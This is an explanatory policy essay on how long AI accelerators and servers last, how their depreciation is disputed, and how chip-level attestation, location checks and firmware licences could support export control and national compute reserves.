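In April 2026, Meta decided to keep some older servers for seven years instead of six. CNAS reports that Meta said buying new ones "cannot keep pace with demand growth". According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which saw internal memos, the change covers servers that do not run AI.

Those six and seven years are service lives. In its accounts, Meta already spread the cost of servers over a shorter period, which was four years until 2022 and five by the end of that year. In 2025 it moved to five and a half years, which cut its reported costs by $2.9 billion, according to The Stack. A server can therefore keep running for more than a year after its value in the accounts reaches zero.

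How much capacity an extra year adds depends on how fast the operator has been growing. If the capacity it buys grows by a factor of G each year and it normally keeps hardware for L years, keeping one more year's purchases raises its total capacity by:

(1 − 1/G) ÷ (G^L − 1)

| Yearly growth in purchases | Gain from a seventh year |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 150% (G = 2.5) | 0.25% |

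The first row needs a separate calculation, since extending service life from six years to seven adds a sixth. The seventh year is a substantial gain for ordinary servers, whose numbers grow slowly, but almost nothing for accelerators bought at the world's recent pace.

Extending the life of ordinary servers can still help AI. Each server Meta keeps reduces its need for new memory, and data centres were expected to take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Extends Server Lifespan to 7 Years Amid AI Chip Shortage*.

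### Three different lifetimes

People who argue about how long an AI chip lasts often mean different things, such as how long it works, how long it is fast enough to train the best models, or how long it makes money for its owner. A chip may still make money after it becomes too slow to train the best models, or stop making money while it still works perfectly.

A chip's useful life in frontier training is the shortest of these. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip design's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, based on only five designs that ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The figure is slightly too high, because developers publish a model weeks or months after training it. It is also counted from the design's release, so a buyer who receives a chip 18 months later can expect about 2.4 years of frontier use from it.

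Cloud companies keep offering chips for much longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google retired its last Nvidia P100 servers in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. Both had dropped the older K80 after about seven. These dates are only a rough guide to profitable use, because a cloud company might keep an unprofitable machine running for a loyal customer. The sample is also biased towards successful products.

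Chips physically last even longer, since none of those chips was withdrawn because it had stopped working. In most records, few GPUs fail permanently each year. The research firm Alpine Macro, quoted by Ma (2025) in *What happens to old AI chips?*, said Google still had seven- to eight-year-old TPUs in full use.

### The dispute over accounting lives

The fourth number in this debate is accounting life, the period over which the owner chooses to spread a chip's cost. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years, or $5,000 a year over eight, so a company that assumes a longer life reports higher profits at first without earning any more cash.

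Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of understating depreciation on AI chips. He argues that the chips last only two to three years, and estimates that the understatement will total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts the useful life at one to three years in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, compared with five to six in company accounts. He worries that cloud companies can use the difference to underprice AI services until customers are locked in.

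He uses Microsoft as an example and assumes it spends about $40 billion a year on computing hardware. Depreciating one year's purchases over three years costs about $13 billion annually, compared with about $7 billion over six years. If spending stays level, this gap is temporary. Total depreciation in the third year would be $40 billion on the three-year schedule and $20 billion on the six-year schedule, but by the sixth year both would be $40 billion. While spending keeps growing, annual costs remain lower on the six-year schedule.

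The physical part of this argument, that chips wear out, is weak. It relies on a three-year limit attributed to the unnamed Google architect, which Goedecke traced to an anonymous post, and the records from Titan and Delta contradict it. Obsolescence is a better argument. Kshirsagar says Nvidia's GB200 runs finished models four to five times as fast as the H100, so customers have little reason to pay the old price for an H100 once the GB200 is easy to get.

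Nvidia replies that old chips move on to easier work. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) says chips are used for training in their first two years, for answering users' requests in the next two, and then for less urgent work such as overnight batch processing. The article predicts that the large cloud companies will settle on an accounting life of five years, down from six. Among smaller AI cloud companies, CoreWeave used six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients, but its five-year forecast is less favorable to the large cloud companies than the six years in their own accounts.

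In December 2025, CITP doubted that there were enough buyers for all those old chips. It argued that H100 rents had fallen to little more than the cost of running the machines, and that H100s would become uneconomic at any rent once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were common. The first claim looks exaggerated. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including the rest of the site, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 14 cents an hour. Buildings, networks and staff add to the cost, but they would have to be very expensive to use up most of the $2.10 hourly rent. The prediction about Blackwell had not come true by November 2026, when those chips had been on sale for well over a year and H100 rents were rising.

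Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, treats the higher rents as evidence against Burry. The rents show that a three-year-old chip can be worth running, but they do not show that a six-year accounting life is right, because they come from a shortage. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that prices in the small market for used chips swing with shortages and gluts, so prices at any one time can mislead in either direction. If the new factories lead to a glut, as happened after 2021, four-year-old chips could earn very little in 2028.

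### What Amazon did with its own servers

Amazon's accounts show how a large operator changed its estimates of its equipment's useful life. The first change below is from SiliconANGLE, and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the others from the company's filings.

| Start of | New accounting life | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Servers: 4 years, up from 3 | Not given |
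| 2022 | Servers: 5 years, up from 4; network equipment: 6, up from 5 | $3.6 billion lower |
| 2024 | Servers: 6 years, up from 5 | $3.2 billion lower |
| 2025 | Some servers and network equipment: 5 years, down from 6 | $1.4 billion higher |

Amazon attributed the 2025 cut to faster technological change, particularly in AI. It also retired some equipment early for the same reason, which led to a charge of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the filing published by CapEdge.

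Yet by February 2026 Amazon had not retired any working A100 servers. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said they were sold out and that some scientific customers could not move to Blackwell because it gives up numerical precision to run AI faster, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). This is compatible with Amazon's early retirements and five-year accounting life, because Amazon did not say which machines it retired early and can keep using servers after five years. The A100's record is also short, since Nvidia released it in 2020 and even the oldest were under six years old. CoreWeave may keep its A100s working until 2029, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*.

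### When replacement pays

CITP is right that an old chip has to justify the electricity it uses. Many data centres cannot get more power, so an operator with a full site has to remove an old machine before it can install a new one. Let q_old and q_new be the work each machine does in a year per kilowatt, p the price of a unit of work, and c the yearly cost of owning the new hardware, again per kilowatt. Replacement pays when:

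p × (q_new − q_old) > c

The old machine's purchase price does not appear because its owner has already spent the money. The cost of electricity does not appear either, because both machines use the same kilowatt. If the owner can sell the old machine, the proceeds reduce c. Paying for new cooling or a new network increases c.

The table uses invented figures in which a new machine does three times as much work per kilowatt as an old one.

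| Per kilowatt per year | New chips plentiful | New chips scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of work | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra income from replacing | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of new hardware | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Result of replacing | Gain of $1,000 | Loss of $2,000 |

The shortage raises the price of computing, which makes the new machine's extra output more valuable. The operator should still keep the old machine, because the price of new hardware has risen even more. Buyers with empty, powered space have driven it up. They lose no old output when they install a new machine, so they gain the full $9,000 it brings in. If electricity costs $1,000, they can pay up to $8,000 for the hardware. An operator with a full site would lose the old machine's output, so it can pay only $6,000.

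Chip designers sometimes charge less than the market would bear, and may make customers queue instead. An operator that gets new chips at an ordinary price has to decide where to put them. At September 2026 rents, an H100 earned about $2.34 an hour for each kilowatt it used, including the site's overhead, and a B200 earned about $3.38. Replacing H100s with B200s would gain about $1.03 per kilowatt each hour before the cost of the hardware, while putting B200s in empty slots would gain nearly all of the $3.38. As long as an operator has powered space left, new chips should go there and the old ones should stay.

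An operator with no space left can replace its old machines and send them to someone who has room. The calculation covers only one site's income, so a machine that is no longer worth the space it takes up in Virginia may still be very useful to a university with spare power.

### Summit and the public research cloud

The United States retired a large public supercomputer shortly before the shortage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened Summit in 2018 with more than 27,000 V100s and switched it off in November 2024, about a year later than first planned, when it was still among the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. The GPUs were in good condition. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of Oak Ridge's V100s had a double-bit error in five and a half years of heavy use.

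American researchers have since had to compete for much more expensive computing. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives them access to computing, has $30 million for fiscal 2026. CNAS calculates that private companies are investing about $23,000 in AI for each dollar of NAIRR funding, and urges Congress to increase that funding because rising prices may shut researchers out. At $2.74 an hour, $30 million would rent about 1,250 H100s for a year, compared with about 1,630 at the December 2025 price of $2.10.

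In theory, Summit could have helped a great deal. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, its V100s had a combined peak speed equal to that of about 3,500 H100s, nearly three times as many as NAIRR's budget can rent. Summit drew roughly 10 megawatts, so a year's electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about $9 million, compared with $84 million to rent 3,500 H100s for a year.

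However, peak speed overstates what Summit could do. Its V100s each had much less memory than an H100, so researchers would have needed to split a large model across many more chips and spend time adapting their software. Summit also needed staff, cooling and replacement parts. The same 10 megawatts could power about 7,000 H100s, which would provide twice Summit's computing but cost over $200 million. Retiring Summit was reasonable at the time, because Oak Ridge had already opened a faster successor, Frontier, and H100 rental prices were falling. By 2026, Summit would have been worth more to researchers than its age suggested, particularly for smaller models and scientific simulations.

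### Retired machines as a reserve

Keeping retired hardware as a reserve avoids the largest cost of building one from new hardware, which is buying the chips. The owner still pays for space, upkeep and testing, and gives up the machines' resale value, which can be high in a shortage.

Retired machines are most useful if some of the hardware keeps running. An agency that took over a machine like Summit could run half of it for public research and use the other half for parts. This would halve the electricity bill and leave the agency with almost 14,000 spare GPUs. At the failure rates seen on Delta, that is far more than it would need, so it could sell or give away most of them. In an emergency, the agency could pause the research and use the running half immediately.

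Some parts of a server may also outlast the rest. Meta estimates that memory modules can work for 10 to 14 years, while it replaces servers after five to seven, according to All About Industries' *Decommissioned, But Not Obsolete*. Network World's *Meta reuses old RAM in new servers with custom bridge chip* describes a chip Meta designed to let new servers use memory modules from old ones. One such server combines 768 gigabytes of new memory with enough older memory to reach a terabyte, and keeps rarely used data in the older, slower memory. This reuse works only for ordinary memory that plugs into a server, not for an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory.

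### Vendor support

An old accelerator also needs software that still supports it. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs, dropped the V100's generation in August 2025, about eight years after launch. Owners can keep running the chips on an older version of CUDA, but new AI programs are increasingly written for newer versions, and an owner who cannot update may be left with security flaws.

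When support lasts eight years from a chip's launch, an operator that buys the chip three years after launch gets only five years of new software versions that support it. If it planned to use the chip for seven years, it will go without them for the last two. A government could set a minimum support period that starts with the last sale and covers security fixes and essential parts such as power supplies and circuit boards. It could begin by adding a clause to its own purchasing contracts, which would need no new law.

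Longer support costs money because engineers who test updates on ten-year-old chips are not working on new ones. The supplier will pass this expense on to customers, many of whom replace their hardware early and gain nothing from the longer support. A rule limited to security fixes would be much cheaper than one that required every new feature to run on old hardware. Suppliers could also have the option of publishing repair manuals and source code when support ends, so that owners or specialist firms can take over. None of these measures helps if an export ban forbids the supplier to provide updates.

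### Disclosure and staggered purchases

Outsiders can rarely tell how old an operator's accelerators are. Rajgopal had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public data, and chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals had. Kshirsagar proposes that government-supported AI infrastructure projects should disclose how long they expect their hardware to last, when they will replace it and what replacement will cost.

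Both call for disclosure mainly for the sake of investors and competition, but it would also help with continuity. A table of how much computing capacity an operator installed each year, and when support for it ends, would show whether most of a hospital network's accelerators are due for replacement at the same time. Operators may object that rivals could work out their plans from it. In that case, they could give the table to the regulator in confidence or publish it after a delay.

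Staggering replacements reduces the risk of a whole fleet ageing at once. Suppose an operator keeps accelerators for five years and deliveries stop for one year. If it replaces the whole fleet at once, there is a one in five chance that the halt will delay every replacement. If it replaces a fifth of the fleet each year, the halt will delay only that fifth. The average delay is the same, but staggering avoids the worst case, in which the whole fleet is overdue. Buying every year also reduces the risk of having to place a large order just after memory prices have doubled.

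The disadvantage of staggered replacement is a mixed fleet. Staff have to maintain several generations of hardware and keep different spares for each, and the fleet may not have enough identical machines for a training job that needs thousands of them. Staggering therefore suits an operator that serves many small requests better than one that trains large models.

### Whether operators know best

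Operators have far better information about their hardware than any regulator, including one that ran an annual survey. *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters* (Li, Piga and colleagues) describes how planners can use daily measurements of performance and power to continually adjust the power budgets of older servers. They have to start planning power for new servers before the chips exist.

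The shortage also supports leaving the decision to operators. Meta, Amazon and CoreWeave kept old machines because customers needed them, not because a government required it. If a regulator had accepted the three-year estimate in late 2025 and required replacement on that schedule, operators would have had to scrap working H100s just before their rents rose. A rule forcing operators to keep old hardware could be just as harmful. In the example with plentiful chips, each kilowatt reserved for an old machine would do one unit of work a year instead of three.

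But an operator deciding whether to keep old hardware considers only what its customers pay. A cloud company that scraps 5,000 old accelerators loses their resale value, while a hospital that needs them in an emergency two years later may lose much more. The operator has no reason to count that loss unless someone pays it to. Operators short of money can also decide badly, and a failing company may sell its hardware abroad or stop maintaining it.

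This is a good reason for governments to buy a reserve, but not for them to decide when operators replace their hardware. If a government wants old accelerators to remain available, it can offer to take them when their owners are ready to replace them, and run them somewhere with spare power. Operators can then still install more efficient machines.

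## Using hardware replacement to introduce verification features

When an operator replaces old accelerators, the new ones can include functions that let an outsider check where a chip is or how its owner uses it. Some researchers see each hardware generation as a chance to add these functions, because the most secure versions need circuits that must be built in during manufacture. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that manufacturers are making more and more chips without such functions, so each year of delay leaves more hardware that is difficult to govern.

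### Attestation, location verification and licences

In attestation, a chip signs a report on its identity or state with a secret key stored inside it. An outsider with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. The report can show, for example, that the chip is running an approved version of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation, and Google uses a similar function to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Proving what a chip has computed is harder. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this still needs research, partly because the H100's protected mode covers one GPU at a time and frontier training uses thousands.

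Location verification builds on attestation. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of t seconds limits the distance d to:

d ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical cable, where light is slower. Timing replies to several servers can narrow down the area. Congestion and indirect routes delay replies, so the method may show which region a chip is in but not which side of a border it is on.

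A periodic operating licence goes further because it controls the chip. A regulator issues a signed file that allows one chip a set amount of work. The chip counts its work and stops, or slows down, when it uses up its allowance. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can apply by email and load the file by hand. Intel already sells processors on which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions.

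### The Chip Security Act

As of 9 December 2026, the US Chip Security Act had not become law, but Congress was considering it as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a summary of press reports, lists the act as one of three chip measures in the bill. The House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures a few days earlier (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

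*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which may differ from the final text. That version would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to detect illegal diversion. Location signals and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and the department would choose between them, so it could meet the deadline without any change to the chips. The rule also wouldn't cover accelerators that stay in the United States, where most AI compute has ended up.

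Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random, since owners can prepare for periodic ones, and that a year is too long to wait. The Semiconductor Industry Association, by contrast, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Independent work supports Foster's account. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that exporters could introduce timed location checks in about a year.

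A former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld says the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The controls would then cover customers who rent accelerators as well as countries that buy them.

### How long development and deployment take

Ansari's 2026 paper, drawing on older research, estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. The development estimate, which CNAS published in January 2024, is for how long leading companies would need to make the hardware secure enough. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* suggests taking about a year off the estimate for the most secure version because of progress since then, but finds little public information on how secure the newer designs are.

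| Feature | Estimated development time | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | About a year | Possible on chips that support attestation |
| Licences in firmware | Up to a year | Possible on some, probably including the H100 |
| Hardened on-chip mechanisms | 18 months to four years | Need new hardware |

The formula 1/G^t, which gives the share of capacity that existing hardware supplies, can be used to check the four years for deployment. Here t is measured from the day every new chip has the feature.

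| Yearly growth factor G | Older chips after two years | After four years | Time until older chips hold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 59% | 35% | 8.8 years |
| 1.5 | 44% | 20% | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 | 16% | 2.6% | 2.5 years |

If wide deployment means 90% of capacity, the four-year estimate holds when capacity grows about 1.8-fold a year. Deployment would take much less time at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, but more than eight years if growth slowed to 1.3-fold.

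Slow development does not change these percentages, but it increases the amount of older hardware. At G = 2.5, the stock of chips without the feature would grow fourfold during 18 months of development and 39-fold during four years. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the absolute amount matters, because a small share of a very large total could still be enough for a big, unmonitored training run.

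### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a world average, but one owner may hold far more old chips than the average suggests. If older chips have fallen to 16% of world capacity and one country owns a quarter of them, that country holds 4% of world capacity in chips without the new features. Barnett expects that some governments could stockpile chips before restrictions begin, much as Chinese companies bought memory before the 2024 ban. However, concentrated holdings can be easier to check. Most AI capacity is in relatively few large data centres, and inspectors can visit ten large sites far more easily than thousands of small ones.

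The formula also assumes that nobody retires old chips. If owners retire every chip after L years and purchases have grown steadily, the older chips' share after t years, up to L, is:

(G^−t − G^−L) ÷ (1 − G^−L)

| Yearly growth factor G | Service life | Older chips after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 years | 37% | None |
| 1.3 | 8 years | 53% | 26% |
| 2.5 | 4 years | 14% | None |
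| 2.5 | 8 years | 16% | 2.5% |

Doubling the service life of accelerators barely slows the spread of verification features while capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, but it slows it much more when growth is low. An operator that keeps its accelerators through a shortage therefore delays verification less than a lasting slowdown in chip production would. If deliveries stop altogether, the new features stop spreading.

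Firmware updates could add some verification features to chips already in service, which would shorten the wait for hardware replacement. A supplier may not be able to force a foreign owner to install the updates, so Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases.

### Why a revocable chip makes a poor reserve

A government that issues licences for chips can stop a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence, but it can do the same to a chip that a partner country bought legally and keeps for emergencies. Owning a licensed chip would therefore give the partner little more security than renting one. When Washington restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the accelerators that had run them remained available for other work. If those accelerators had needed weekly licences, a similar order could have stopped them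 within about a week, even in a partner's own building.

Licences can also fail when nobody intends to withhold them. A cyberattack on the licensing office, or the loss of its signing key, could eventually stop every chip that depends on the office. This common-cause failure would affect even sites that share no building, power supply or operator.

A licence that expires on a fixed date can run out while the chip is in storage. Petrie's design avoids this by counting clock cycles, which an unpowered chip does not use. However, switching the chip off cancels the rest of a partly used licence, so a stored chip needs an unused licence ready when its owner turns it on.

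Petrie treats a stock of unused licences as a weakness, because it would let owners keep computing after a regulator stopped issuing new ones. Regulators could prevent this by asking for evidence that owners had used their old licences before granting more. But a country that does not issue the licences needs a reserve that keeps working after the regulator stops granting them, so the same safeguard would defeat the reserve's purpose.

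### Location checks without a shutdown power

The compromise that would least weaken a reserve is to check where chips are without being able to turn them off. Avellar and Grunewald propose methods that detect violations and leave the response to investigators. A chip that fails a location check keeps running, though its owner may face penalties or lose the right to buy more chips. During a dispute, a country could refuse the checks and still use its hardware.

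The checks have to suit how the country holds its reserve. A timed check works only on a chip that is running and connected, so it cannot find boxed spares or chips in a data centre cut off from outside networks.

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Best use in a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | High | Connected chips doing interruptible work |
| On-site inspections | High | Boxed spares and isolated data centres |
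| Requests to return randomly chosen chips | High | Boxed spares |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Checks between inspections |

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a large reserve is missing, checking 59 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% is missing, they need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers barely change with the size of the reserve, so even a very large one needs only a short visit. The US export agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work.

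The disadvantage for the supplier is that detection comes after the chips have gone. The buyer has to worry that a later firmware update could add a way to shut the chips down. CNAS presents the ability to change export rules through a software update as an advantage of on-chip mechanisms, but a partner could see it as a reason not to trust the mechanisms. A sales contract could let the buyer test and refuse updates, though refusing them could leave security flaws unfixed.

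### Long licences and joint control

If a supplier insists on licences, it can issue longer ones. A two-year licence that the owner renews every year always leaves at least a year of operation. That would outlast an interruption like the 18-day one in June 2026, but probably not the two to four years or more it takes to build a chip factory. The supplier would have to accept that a diverted chip could run for up to two years. This matters less in a fast-growing market, because the chip would be a much smaller share of world capacity by then.

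Joint control would divide the decision among several governments. Petrie suggests that chips could require signatures from all of several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. The rule strongly affects whether a reserve can be used in an emergency. If each of three governments independently had a 10% chance of refusing to sign, the chance of the reserve being blocked would be about 27% if all three had to sign and about 3% if only two did.

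| Who has to sign | Chance that the chip gets no licence |
|---|---|
| One particular government | 10% |
| All three | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% |

Requiring every government to sign gives each one a veto and makes the reserve less dependable than one with a single issuer. A two-out-of-three rule is much safer, but allies often act together. If half of each government's 10% risk of refusing came from disputes in which all three would refuse, the chance of getting no licence under that rule would rise to about 5.8%.

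The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a version of joint control with open-source mechanisms, so that every party could audit them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports such hardware checks from the viewpoint of countries that depend on foreign computing. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unsupervised ones, and wants an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Ansari notes that the agency cannot remotely switch off a country's reactors, and nobody has designed a shared shutdown power in detail. The United States would also have to give up a power it could otherwise hold alone.

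Joint control is therefore too uncertain to plan a reserve around. A partner could more realistically accept licences on its large commercial clusters and, for a small emergency stock, negotiate inspections that do not include the power to shut it down. The tamper-evident hardware CNAS proposes could support such a deal, because it keeps a permanent trace of any interference, which inspectors could look for between emergencies.

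### Cost, security and privacy

Simple location checks would cost very little. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million, about the price of 33 H100s at $30,000 each, to set up and run several dozen servers for several years. Hardened mechanisms would cost more to develop and test, though O'Gara and colleagues expect the extra cost to be small compared with the price of a leading accelerator.

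Maintenance may be the larger expense. A tamper-resistant enclosure could keep technicians from reaching a faulty chip, and a rule that lets a chip communicate only with an approved group could stop them from moving it to another server. Either would make it harder to keep a cluster running with parts from broken machines. O'Gara and colleagues do not settle how to approve replacements securely. False alarms would add to the work. A mechanism that wrongly disabled each chip once in 1,000 years would disable about ten a year in a cluster of 10,000, and a faulty update could disable every chip at once.

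Security researchers also worry that a licensing system would give attackers a valuable new target. CNAS recommends public prizes for finding flaws and a gradual rollout that starts in less hostile settings, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. Location checks carry less risk, because an attacker who compromised them could use them to create false reports but not to stop a country's computing.

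A system for checking exports could grow into general surveillance of what people compute, which is the privacy objection. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, replies that companies rather than the government would show where their chips are, and that isolated data centres could use audits. CNAS adds that a chip can prove a specific fact without revealing the owner's data. These replies are convincing for location, which takes little information to check, but weaker for rules about how owners use their chips, because stronger proof generally requires more disclosure. Barnett warns that governments may refuse even location checks at military sites. A defence reserve might therefore stay outside the system.

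### Chips made outside the mandate

A mandate reaches only the chips that participating countries can control. CNAS argues that a few allied countries would be enough, because they cover the supply chain for the most advanced chips. China is trying to end that dependence. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. If a share u of new computing capacity comes from makers outside the mandate, the total share without the features after t years is:

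1/G^t + u × (1 − 1/G^t)

| Share of new capacity outside the mandate | Without the features after two years, at G = 2.5 | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 24% | 12% |
| 25% | 37% | 27% |

The total never falls below u, however long the mandate lasts. For now u is probably small, since Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Barnett adds that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. But if companies started developing hardened mechanisms at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, by Ansari's estimate. Chinese factories may supply much more of the world by then. Location checks that take a year to introduce are much less exposed to this risk.

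Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that verification would slow the spread of Chinese chips, because Washington could approve more exports if it could see where they went. Access to more chips is also the best argument for a partner to accept some control. A country might have to choose between 100 accelerators that need a renewable licence to run and 60 that do not. If there is a 10% chance that the issuer will refuse renewal in an emergency, the licensed option provides an average of 90 working accelerators in an emergency, so it is the better choice for ordinary growth. But if renewal is refused, it provides none, so a country that needs 20 accelerators to keep its hospitals and power grid running should first secure 20 that the issuer cannot shut down.
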